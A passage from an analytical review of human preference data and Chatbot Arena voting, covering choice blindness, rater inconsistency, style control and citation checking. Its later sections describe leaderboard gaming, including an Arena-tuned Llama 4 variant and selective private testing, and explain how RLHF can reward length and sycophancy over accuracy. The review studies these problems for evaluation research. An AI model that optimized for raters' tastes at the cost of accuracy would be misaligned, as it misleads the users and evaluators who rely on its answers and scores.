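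How well workers find errors seems to depend mostly on where the evidence is. They did best when they could answer from the responses alone, which also fits their success at noticing one-sided answers. A long source makes checking slower, but the Mechanical Turk workers showed that a short source doesn't guarantee careful checking.

Workers agreed more when they compared two answers, at least on qualities that are visible in the text. When Gienapp and colleagues had workers rate answers one at a time and then removed the weakest workers, agreement (alpha) was still only 0.21, about half the figure for pairs. But some of the agreement on pairs may only reflect a shared preference for bulleted lists, which are easier to skim and which the workers ranked well above essays and news articles for overall quality.

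Marking exact words is harder than giving a single verdict because there are more ways to get it wrong. It also makes false alarms easier to see.

More judges per item help when their mistakes are independent. If r is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the average of k judges is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is the alpha of 0.19 from CrowdRAG-25, the formula predicts that five judges would reach a reliability of 0.54 and twenty would reach 0.82. The formula doesn't hold for mistakes that judges share. If everyone accepts a plausible falsehood, adding judges only makes the wrong verdict look more certain, as happened with the unanimous votes on inconsistent texts.

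The hotel study may show such a shared habit. In the task where workers judged whole highlights, about 20 of the 30 workers for each highlight passed the check. Among those who passed, the share who reported a hallucination correlated at 0.63 with a crude measure of how few of the highlight's words appeared in the description. Schmidtová and colleagues take this as support for using word overlap as an automatic check, but it may also mean that the workers were looking for matching words themselves.

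Screening workers by approval record improves their agreement with each other more clearly than their accuracy. Nahum and colleagues also examined SummEval, a collection of summaries that crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5. The workers all had at least 10,000 approved tasks, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.50, close to the experts' 0.58. Yet their ratings barely correlated with the experts' ratings. Experience with the task may be a better sign of accuracy, since workers who judged more of the paired texts were more accurate. However, most workers stopped after a few, and those who continued may have been more accurate from the start.

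People can agree closely about factual errors when the task is narrow. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers per language trained for 45 minutes, then compared original sentences with edited versions containing false claims. Their kappas ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked responses from 17 models against verified answers, with kappas between 0.94 and 0.98. Neither group is described as crowd workers, so training or motivation may explain some of the difference. But both groups also had the correct text in front of them, so they didn't have to do the search that the crowd workers often skipped.

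## Workers who did not notice that their choice had been swapped

A worker who has read two responses carefully ought to notice when the next page presents the rejected one as their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the choices of 50 Prolific workers in this way, and they missed 91% of the swaps. (Wenbin Wu is not the Wu of Wu and Aji.) This small, single-author preprint is weaker evidence about preference data than that figure suggests.

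### Choice blindness

The method comes from a psychology experiment that Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face in each pair. The researchers then showed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but for three pairs they used a card trick to substitute the other face. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) report in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* that participants noticed the swap at once only 13% of the time. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

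The detection rate depends heavily on whether researchers count people who say nothing at the time but mention the swap later. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* counted both immediate and later reports, and its 60 participants detected 34% of the swaps between neutral faces. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of 87 adolescents detected a change immediately, but over half did so in retrospect. Some of the later reports may be hindsight, because asking people whether anything odd happened can make them suspicious.

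### Fifty workers and 200 swaps

Wu took 300 pairs of short responses from the public dataset of choices by Anthropic's crowd workers. Each participant saw 20 of these pairs and picked the better response in each. After ten of the 20 choices, participants saw a new page with a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for their reasons. Four of those ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected. The page had no A or B label, and participants couldn't look back at the pair.

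Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the undetected share, calculated as if the swaps were independent. They weren't quite independent, because 11 of the 50 participants made all 18 objections. Allowing for this widens the interval by only one or two percentage points on each side.

A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the response on the page was not the one they had chosen. Participants who only criticized the response counted as having missed the swap. In a questionnaire at the end, nine of the 39 who had never objected described the swap, bringing the number of participants who showed some awareness of it to 20 out of 50.

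Language models sorted the 200 written reasons according to which response they described, and Wu checked the results by hand:

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An objection | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Reasons that fit the swapped-in response | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
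| Reasons that could fit either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

Wu's main example comes from the third row, where the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The worker chose a response explaining that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The next page instead showed a response saying that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker praised this response as "specific and accurate information" that clears up misconceptions.

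This example reflects less badly on the worker than it seems to. Venus is the brightest object in the sky after the sun and the moon, and Lucifer is an old Latin name for it as the morning star, so the detail the worker praised is true of the planet. The response is still poor because it puts the sun in the night sky and never explains the name. But the worker had first chosen a response that did explain the name over this one, so the choice that would have gone into a training set was a good one.

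### The original choice could still be right

Wu argues that workers who notice a swap but don't object produce the same corrupted training signal as workers who don't notice, but the experiment doesn't show this. Wu swapped the choice after the worker had made it, whereas a company collecting preference data records the worker's choice without showing them a false one. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but the human experiment provides no evidence that choice blindness reverses labels in practice. If workers also changed their minds to match the swap, their later choices might be worse. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, mention earlier findings of this kind, but those findings also depend on somebody making the swap.

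The result matters more for studies that use written explanations to screen out careless workers, as Clark and colleagues and Nahum and colleagues did. Wu's participants wrote about as much and took about as long to explain a choice they hadn't made as one they had. An explanation can therefore show that a worker read something without showing that the stated reasons led to the choice.

A result more relevant to training is that participants picked the response that the dataset lists as preferred only 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers. With 1,000 choices, 56.1% is clearly above the 50% expected by chance and clearly below 63%. If one response in every pair is really better, and the participants and the dataset's original workers are equally good at picking it, each group would pick it about 67% of the time, since the two groups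 would then agree on about 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 56% of pairs.

Low agreement doesn't prove that either group was careless. The dataset combines judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, while Wu's participants only had to choose the better response, so the two groups may have applied different standards. Many of the pairs may also have been nearly equal in quality.

### Weak memory, politeness or shallow reading

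Forgetting is unlikely to explain most of the cases in which workers did not mention the swap. Workers saw the page for giving their reasons within about a second of choosing, and in 69 cases the worker described the earlier response even though it was no longer on the screen.

Sagana and colleagues tested the role of memory directly by asking 88 participants to rate how sympathetic 20 women's faces looked on a scale from 1 to 10. Participants then had to justify some of their ratings, including three that the researchers had secretly moved by three points. They noticed 41% of these changes. Later, the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals. Participants gave the exact original for 46% of the altered ratings and 46% of the unaltered ones, and gave the altered number only 3% of the time. They did almost as well when they had missed the change (43%)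 as when they had noticed it (52%), a difference that could be due to chance. Some may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings, but in either case they hadn't adopted the false rating as their own.

Some workers probably said nothing out of politeness or to avoid trouble. The nine workers who described the swap only in the questionnaire may have noticed it earlier and kept quiet. A worker who sees the wrong response may assume they clicked the wrong button or the website has a fault. Objecting takes effort and earns nothing, and the worker may worry that the client will reject the submission. Sagana and colleagues cite earlier studies that ruled out compliance as an explanation for choice blindness, but laboratory participants, unlike crowd workers, have no approval rating to protect.

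Shallow reading must account for much of the rest, but it matters which page the workers skimmed. The workers who gave the 69 reasons that fit the original choice had read at least part of the response they chose and probably didn't read the second page. Skipping the second page does no harm to preference data. In the 42 cases where the reasons fit the swapped-in response, the worker did read the second page but may have barely read the first. The 71 vague comments are hard to interpret because Wu sorted only the reasons that followed a swap, so we don't know how often the same workers wrote "Good response" about a choice they really had made.

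Some swaps may also have been hard to notice because the two responses were similar. Wu excluded a pair only if turning one response into the other required edits totaling a tenth or less of its length. People who see little difference between two responses have little reason to object when one replaces the other. Wu doesn't report whether workers noticed more swaps when the responses differed more.

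The experiment also didn't measure how many responses contained factual errors, or whether workers chose the ones that did. It shows that a worker's account of a choice is unreliable, but the choice itself may be sound. For future work, Wu suggests testing this by showing a worker the same pair again and checking whether they choose the same response.

### Do people give the same rating twice?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in existing data. They argue that many annotations don't record a settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may give a nearly random answer months later. They call such answers non-attitudes. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever a question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different preference.

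This complicates the explanation that workers let errors pass because they care more about content. A worker with that priority should forgive a misspelling consistently. A worker with no settled view might forgive it one day and penalize it the next, so a single choice reveals little about that worker's priorities.

The first test used PRISM, a collection of ratings that people gave to chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache 89 one time and 15 another. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as not reading the reply, and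 one as a real but unsettled view.

These labels depend on the researchers' reading of the content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classed every inconsistent rating of generic content as a non-attitude. But carelessness would produce the same scores. A change of context could too, because a reply that suits one conversation may be useless in another. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

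The wider figure for PRISM is unreliable too. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 20%, had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those pairs contained identical responses, and people have good reason to score different responses differently.

### Two wordings of the same request

The second test used a dataset of harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific workers each rated 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The workers were judging requests to a chatbot, not its responses.

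Ghafouri and colleagues identified seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three made the same request in different words. A worker's two ratings for these pairs were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, a worker gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

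The wordings may not have been equivalent. On average, workers rated one of the reactor requests 15 points higher than the other, so many apparently saw a difference in meaning. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, only one version adds "without exploiting them", an explicit sign of safe intent that should lower a harm rating by the researchers' own criteria.

The headline figure for this dataset, 240 inconsistencies in 673 pairs of ratings (36%), is also inflated because it includes all seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different ratings for four of them. In over 100 of the 240 cases, the worker gave a clearly higher rating to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

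### Removing the inconsistent workers

To find out whether inconsistency affects majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms workers by another measure. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each worker and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the worker's ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of that worker's ratings

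A ratio near 1 means that a worker's ratings within a theme vary about as much as a random selection of that worker's ratings. The researchers interpret this as weak or absent preferences, but it could equally reflect careful judgment. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts at many levels of harm, so ratings within a theme ought to vary. Suppose a theme has five prompts, ranging from harmless to dangerous, and a worker rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variance is 1,000. If random groups of that worker's ratings also have an average variance of 1,000, the ratio is 1, although the worker may have ranked all five prompts correctly. A worker who rates every prompt in the theme about 80 gets a much lower ratio.

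Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five workers, with a cutoff of 50 for calling a prompt harmful. According to the abstract, filtering out the more inconsistent workers flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix doesn't support that figure. Compared with panels drawn from all the workers, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the simulation used all 150 prompts, filtering out the inconsistent workers flipped 11% of them. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 out of 150, or 18.7%. But the 11 verdicts changed when the simulation removed the more consistent workers, not the less consistent ones.

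The abstract also says that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. In the analysis, 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves of the workers, and the more consistent half gave the higher harm ratings. Removing one half would shift the overall mean by only about half that.

Verdicts change easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues designed it to study disagreement. They aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small change in ratings can move a prompt across the cutoff.

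Consistency does not make the stricter workers right either, because whether a borderline request is harmful depends partly on values, and neither group's ratings can settle it. The results are even weaker evidence about factual errors, since a worker who wrongly believes that a US president needs 250 electoral votes to win can answer consistently and still be wrong every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these results, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they give no separate figures for this group. They also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted a worker's inconsistency ratio, so screening on such traits wouldn't help. To find unstable ratings, they recommend repeating 5–8% of each worker's items, with at least 20 other items in between.

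### A proposal to study raters under strain

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that workers under sustained stress, for example after reading a lot of disturbing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. They include a plan for testing this but present no data.

They argue that such a shift wouldn't average out. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that workers under strain make a fifth of all judgments and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to prefer the more comforting response. The overall preference for that response then rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 53%, for example, corresponds to about 21 Elo points.

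Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would measure the emotional style of an open model at three successive stages of its training. They acknowledge that the study couldn't show that strain changes anyone's choices, because it would involve no raters. A more direct test would measure whether workers' preference for comforting responses grows as they see more disturbing material, but that requires records that companies don't publish.

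## Model rankings built on lay judgments: imitation models and Chatbot Arena

A ranking of models combines thousands of choices, so one careless choice matters much less than a mistake that many judges share. In 2023, crowd workers' choices made small models that imitated ChatGPT look nearly as good as the original. Chatbot Arena, a widely cited public ranking, relies on volunteers instead of paid workers, and both its founders and its critics have checked samples of the volunteers' votes.

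### Small models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that these models performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT's responses. The training data combined about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online with about 37,000 examples from other public sources.

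Mechanical Turk workers compared an imitation model's response with ChatGPT's on each of 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which, and could rate the two as equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the 71 workers who took part earned about $15 an hour. The researchers left out coding prompts because they didn't think crowd workers could judge the answers reliably.

The workers rated about 70% of the imitation responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so the imitation model may not have won most comparisons. If 40% of the verdicts were ties, for example, each model would have won 30% of the time.

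The imitation models did much worse on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions such as what the bird in *The Lion King* is called. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The smaller LLaMA's score fell from 17 to 10. Scores on tests of general knowledge and coding didn't improve either.

What the models had learned was ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's, and used a second set of ChatGPT responses to estimate how close a perfect imitation would come:

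| Similarity to ChatGPT's responses | LLaMA before training | After the most training | ChatGPT compared with itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

One question was how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of training a system by trial and error. Both models' answers had an overview, a list of differences and a summary. But the imitation model's answer included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or much time may miss such errors because the answers sound confident and are well organized.

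That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. Nobody counted the factual errors in the 255 pairs of responses, and the workers never judged the answers to Natural Questions. Many of the prompts may have asked for story ideas, emails or similar text, which a model can write well even if it recalls facts poorly. The workers also gave higher ratings to imitation models built on larger base models, so they were responding to more than style.

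The fall from 20 to 15 may also exaggerate the loss of knowledge. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for answering in a full sentence instead of just "Zazu". Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks. It is safer to conclude that the imitation training added no general factual knowledge, and that the workers' ratings did not reveal this.

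A different kind of judge might have produced the same result. When GPT-4 compared the responses, it showed the same trends as the workers, though it favored ChatGPT slightly more than they did.

### Chatbot Arena and its voters

Vicuna was one of these imitation models, and several of its developers also built Chatbot Arena, which opened to the public in spring 2023. The site later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026, when the company behind it claimed more than 5 million monthly users.

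A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and sees responses from two anonymous models side by side (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may still vote as often as they like, and only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking.

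These voters differ from crowd workers in ways that could make them better or worse judges. They are unpaid, so stopping to check a fact doesn't change what they earn. Nobody screens them for skill. They also ask their own questions. A programmer who asks for code can run it, and a hobbyist testing the models may already know the right answer. Someone who asks because they don't know has only the two responses to go on. Chiang and colleagues expect most voters to be enthusiasts and researchers.

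The Arena originally used Elo ratings but switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which it fits to all the votes together. Unlike in Wu and Aji's calculation, the order of the votes therefore doesn't affect the scores.

### How often voters agreed with people who checked the facts

To test the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models. Two graduate students at Berkeley judged the same responses without knowing which model had written them. They were told to check the facts with a search engine, and took three to five minutes per comparison.

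| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters agree with expert 1 / expert 2 | 72.8% / 77.8% | 73.8% / 83.1% |
| The experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 / expert 2 | 89.4% / 86.9% | 82.5% / 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues, who founded the Arena, take these figures as evidence that the votes are of decent quality. They put the difference between the two kinds of agreement at 5–10 percentage points and attribute it mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

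The experts agreed with each other about 15 percentage points more often than with the voters when the opponent was Llama-2-13B, but only about one point more often when it was GPT-3.5-Turbo. The sample was small, so some of that variation is probably due to chance.

The agreement rates are also less impressive because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons. If the experts seldom declared ties, someone who voted for GPT-4-Turbo every time, without reading anything, would have agreed with them 82–89% of the time, whereas the actual voters agreed with them 73–83% of the time.

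The win rates support the Arena better. Voters and experts both ranked GPT-4-Turbo clearly above its opponents, though voters by a smaller margin. Converted to Elo points, its lead over Llama-2-13B was about 250 with voters and 350 with experts, and its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo was about 200 and 315. This shows that voters can rank two very unequal models correctly, but people mostly consult a leaderboard to choose between models of similar quality, and the test included no such pair.

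Later evidence also suggests that votes reflect ability to some extent. In a preliminary economics paper, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analyzed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Voters tended to prefer models with high benchmark scores, and higher scores on knowledge tests were associated with more votes for every kind of prompt. However, benchmark scores describe models rather than individual responses. A voter may like a strong model's response for its clear explanation without noticing whether the facts are right. Voters also strongly disliked tentative responses, much as Hosking's workers did.

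### What averaging can and cannot cancel

Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and has collected millions since. With this many votes, individual mistakes have little effect on the rankings. Random clicks narrow the gaps between models without changing their order, and opposite preferences cancel out if they are equally common and equally strong.

A bias that most voters share doesn't cancel. Suppose that careful judges would prefer model A to model B 52% of the time, but that B writes longer responses and voters' liking for length shifts the result by 5 percentage points. A then wins 47% of the time on average, however many people vote. The typical error in the measured win rate is

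√(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the win rate and n the number of votes. With a bias of 5 points and 100 votes, chance adds another 5 points, and the typical error is about 7. With 10,000 votes, chance adds only half a point, and the error is still 5.

More votes can make the result more misleading. After 100 votes, A's win rate of 47% is well within the range of chance, and a sensible reader would call the models equal. After 10,000 votes, the same rate is six standard errors below 50%, so B ranks first with high statistical confidence. The usual confidence interval accounts only for the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, so the published score does not show the bias.

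Missed errors can distort a ranking even when voters have no preference for length or tone. If voters don't notice wrong dates, for example, a model gets no credit for making fewer of them. The ranking then reflects only what voters can see, such as clarity and detail. This does no harm if the clearest model is also the most accurate, but the imitation models show that a model can be clear without being accurate.

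Removing unusual voters doesn't help with this problem. Chiang and colleagues describe a test that compares each voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary voters. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. But the test flags people who vote differently from the crowd, so it can't detect a mistake that the crowd shares. It might be more likely to flag a voter who checked every fact than one who always chose the longer response.

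### Adjusting the scores for style

The Arena's main defense against shared bias is a statistical correction called style control. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the Arena's founders explain that they wanted to separate what a model says from how it says it. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models. Style control adds four measurable differences between the responses: their length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that A beats B becomes

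P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The β terms are the strengths of the models, as before. Each z measures one difference in style, and each γ estimates how much that difference affects votes. For length, the calculation starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This expresses the difference in length as a share of the two responses' combined length. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the values so that the four effects are comparable.

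The calculation estimates all the β and γ values together from the same votes. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because each model's responses vary in length from question to question. If every model does better when its response is the longer one, γ₁ rises, and models that are always wordy lose the advantage that length gave them. The leaderboard then ranks the models by β alone.

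Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response that is one unit longer beats an equally good one 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. The length effect is large enough to reorder models that are close together, and several did change places:

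| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length only | Adjusted for formatting only | Adjusted for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These models are from 2024, and several share a rank because their scores were too close to separate. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini are smaller, cheaper models that had ranked level with much stronger ones. Grok-2 had shared second place with two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which stayed there while Grok-2 fell to fifth.

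LMSYS calls the formatting effects secondary, but adjusting for formatting raised Claude 3 Opus far more than adjusting for length did. The post lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, although its overall rank in the table stayed at 6.

LMSYS acknowledges that its correction for length has a weakness, because longer responses are sometimes better, for instance when they show the steps of a calculation. If voters choose a response because it explains more, the correction treats their preference as an effect of length and removes it from the model's score. Only an experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same could separate the effects of length and content, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials.

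Style control also doesn't correct for errors that voters miss. If two responses have the same length and formatting and one contains a false date, all four z values are zero and the vote counts as before. The adjustment usefully makes it harder to win by writing more, but it can't raise a model's score for accuracy that voters didn't notice. The four measures also leave out confident wording, the feature associated with the most missed errors in Hosking's experiment.

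Arena still uses style control with the Bradley-Terry model.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are meant to make facts easier to check. From March to May 2025, the site ran a separate section for models that search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 12,000 votes from that section, adding features of the responses to the Bradley-Terry model, much as in style control.

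Voters preferred longer responses (an effect of 0.334) and responses with more citations (0.209). The effect of length was less than half as large for questions that asked only for a fact, so the preference for longer responses depended on the type of question.

The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the text. For about 100 English conversations of each type, such as requests for facts or recommendations, a language model split the responses into claims and classified the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had an effect of 0.29 on votes, and irrelevant ones had an effect of 0.27. On the same assumption about units as before, either kind raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect.

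Miroyan and colleagues conclude that voters don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. Few voters can have opened the links, since those who did would often have seen that the page was about something else. Longer responses have room for more citations of both kinds, so some of the apparent preference for citations may be a preference for length.

The result shows that voters reward citations, a sign of accuracy, without checking them. It doesn't measure how many factual errors voters missed, because an irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false. Łajewska's crowd workers gave similar ratings whether or not an answer had a source, but they rated one answer at a time. Voters who see two answers side by side can easily notice that one has more links.

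### Surge AI's claim that 52% of votes are wrong

The harshest criticism of the Arena comes from Surge AI, which sells expert annotation and so has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes. The company says it examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It also says that voters skim for two seconds and pick the response that is longer and has more bold text and emojis.

In one of its two examples, the winning response claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so anyone who calculated the areas would have caught the mistake. In the other, the winning response misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz*, an error a voter could catch only by knowing the film well or looking it up.

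The examples look like real errors, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, or how often its reviewers agreed with each other. The reviewers agreed with voters 48% of the time. If they could only pick one response or the other, that is slightly below the 50% expected by chance, which could happen if the sample contained mostly close calls or disputed votes. If they could also choose a tie or "both are bad", chance agreement would be lower and 48% would be better than guessing.

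A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, although Surge AI heads this section of its article "52% Wrong". Some prompts have no correct answer, and the two Berkeley experts disagreed with each other in 10–20% of comparisons even though one model was usually much better. Surge AI also gives no evidence for the two seconds. Still, its 52% is about twice the 17–27% rate at which the Berkeley experts disagreed with voters. Some of that increase could come from closer matches between better models or from how Surge AI selected votes.

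The Arena uses style control to address the complaint about length and formatting. Surge AI dismisses such corrections as an attempt to get rigorous evaluation out of bad data. Surge AI is right that the corrections can't recover information about accuracy that the votes don't contain. But its broader claim that the votes are useless doesn't fit the Berkeley comparison or Caoui's results.

Arena has commercial interests of its own, because it earns money by selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

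### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, Meta entered a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which wasn't the version of Llama 4 Maverick it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and tightened their rules. Surge AI reproduces the experimental model's answer to "what time is it?", which used bold text, emojis and several bulleted options but didn't give a time.

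The episode shows that a developer can tune a model to voters' tastes, but not how much the model's success depended on factual errors, since a long, cheerful response can also be correct.

*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison's post from later that month, discusses a broader complaint, made in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), that the Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will be partly luck. With 1,000 votes each, a rating has a standard error of about 11 Elo points, so the best of ten identical versions will look about 17 points better than it is.

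A later LMArena policy still lets companies test several versions, but marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after its release. The new votes remove the effect of luck from the score but not the effect of biases that voters share, because a version that a company chose for its appeal to earlier voters will appeal to later ones for the same reasons.

### Voters became harder to please

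Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of these votes on average, and its share on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

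The same voters became harsher over time, and those who joined in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who joined in 2023. The researchers suggest that people may have come to expect more, or may have read more closely and noticed more flaws. The vote log doesn't include the prompts or responses, so nobody can use it to check whether the rejected responses contained more errors than the voters had previously accepted.

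Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change in 2024, which makes it less likely that voters were reading more closely. If voters had become much better at spotting errors, and the stronger model made fewer of them, it should have won more often. Higher expectations among voters fit the flat share better, though these votes may have come from different kinds of questions at the end of the period than at the start.

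Chen and colleagues recommend relying on comparisons between models, which stayed stable while absolute judgments shifted. That is sensible for tracking progress, but a stable ranking can still be biased. If voters liked long responses equally in January and August 2024, their preference would have distorted both months' rankings in the same way.

Arena now has an "alignment" ranking category that covers unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims to have completed a task, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report from 2026. If ordinary votes determine the scores in this category, a false attribution will count against a model only when a voter notices it.

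## What a model learns from judgments that miss errors

When judges miss an error, a leaderboard becomes slightly less accurate. If developers train a model on the same choices, the missed error also affects the model's later answers, because training reinforces whatever the judges tended to choose. This can go wrong even if judges don't like errors, as long as they reward accuracy less than something the model can supply more easily, such as length.

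### A worked example

Wu and Aji didn't train a reward model, but their ratings allow a rough estimate of what one would learn. This estimate is only an illustration and doesn't come from their paper. Crowd workers rated the long correct response 66 Elo points above the long one with several major factual errors. One Elo point is about 0.00576 reward units, so a reward model that matched the workers' choices would add about 0.38 units (66 × 0.00576) for removing those errors.

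| Change to the response | Reward from crowd workers' choices | Reward from experts' choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove several major factual errors from a long response | +0.38 | +1.55 |
| Lengthen a correct response from 50 words to 100 | +0.70 | +0.77 |
| Lengthen a correct response from 50 words to 100, but add several major factual errors | +0.32 | −0.79 |

With crowd workers' judgments, adding 50 words to a response increases the reward nearly twice as much as removing about three serious errors. With experts' judgments, removing the errors increases it twice as much as adding the words. These ratios matter more than the absolute size of the increases, because developers can rescale the reward or optimize it more strongly.

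RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this process:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose that a model starts out giving four kinds of response equally often: long or short, and correct or with several major errors. Half of its responses are wrong and half are short. Training would change those shares as follows:

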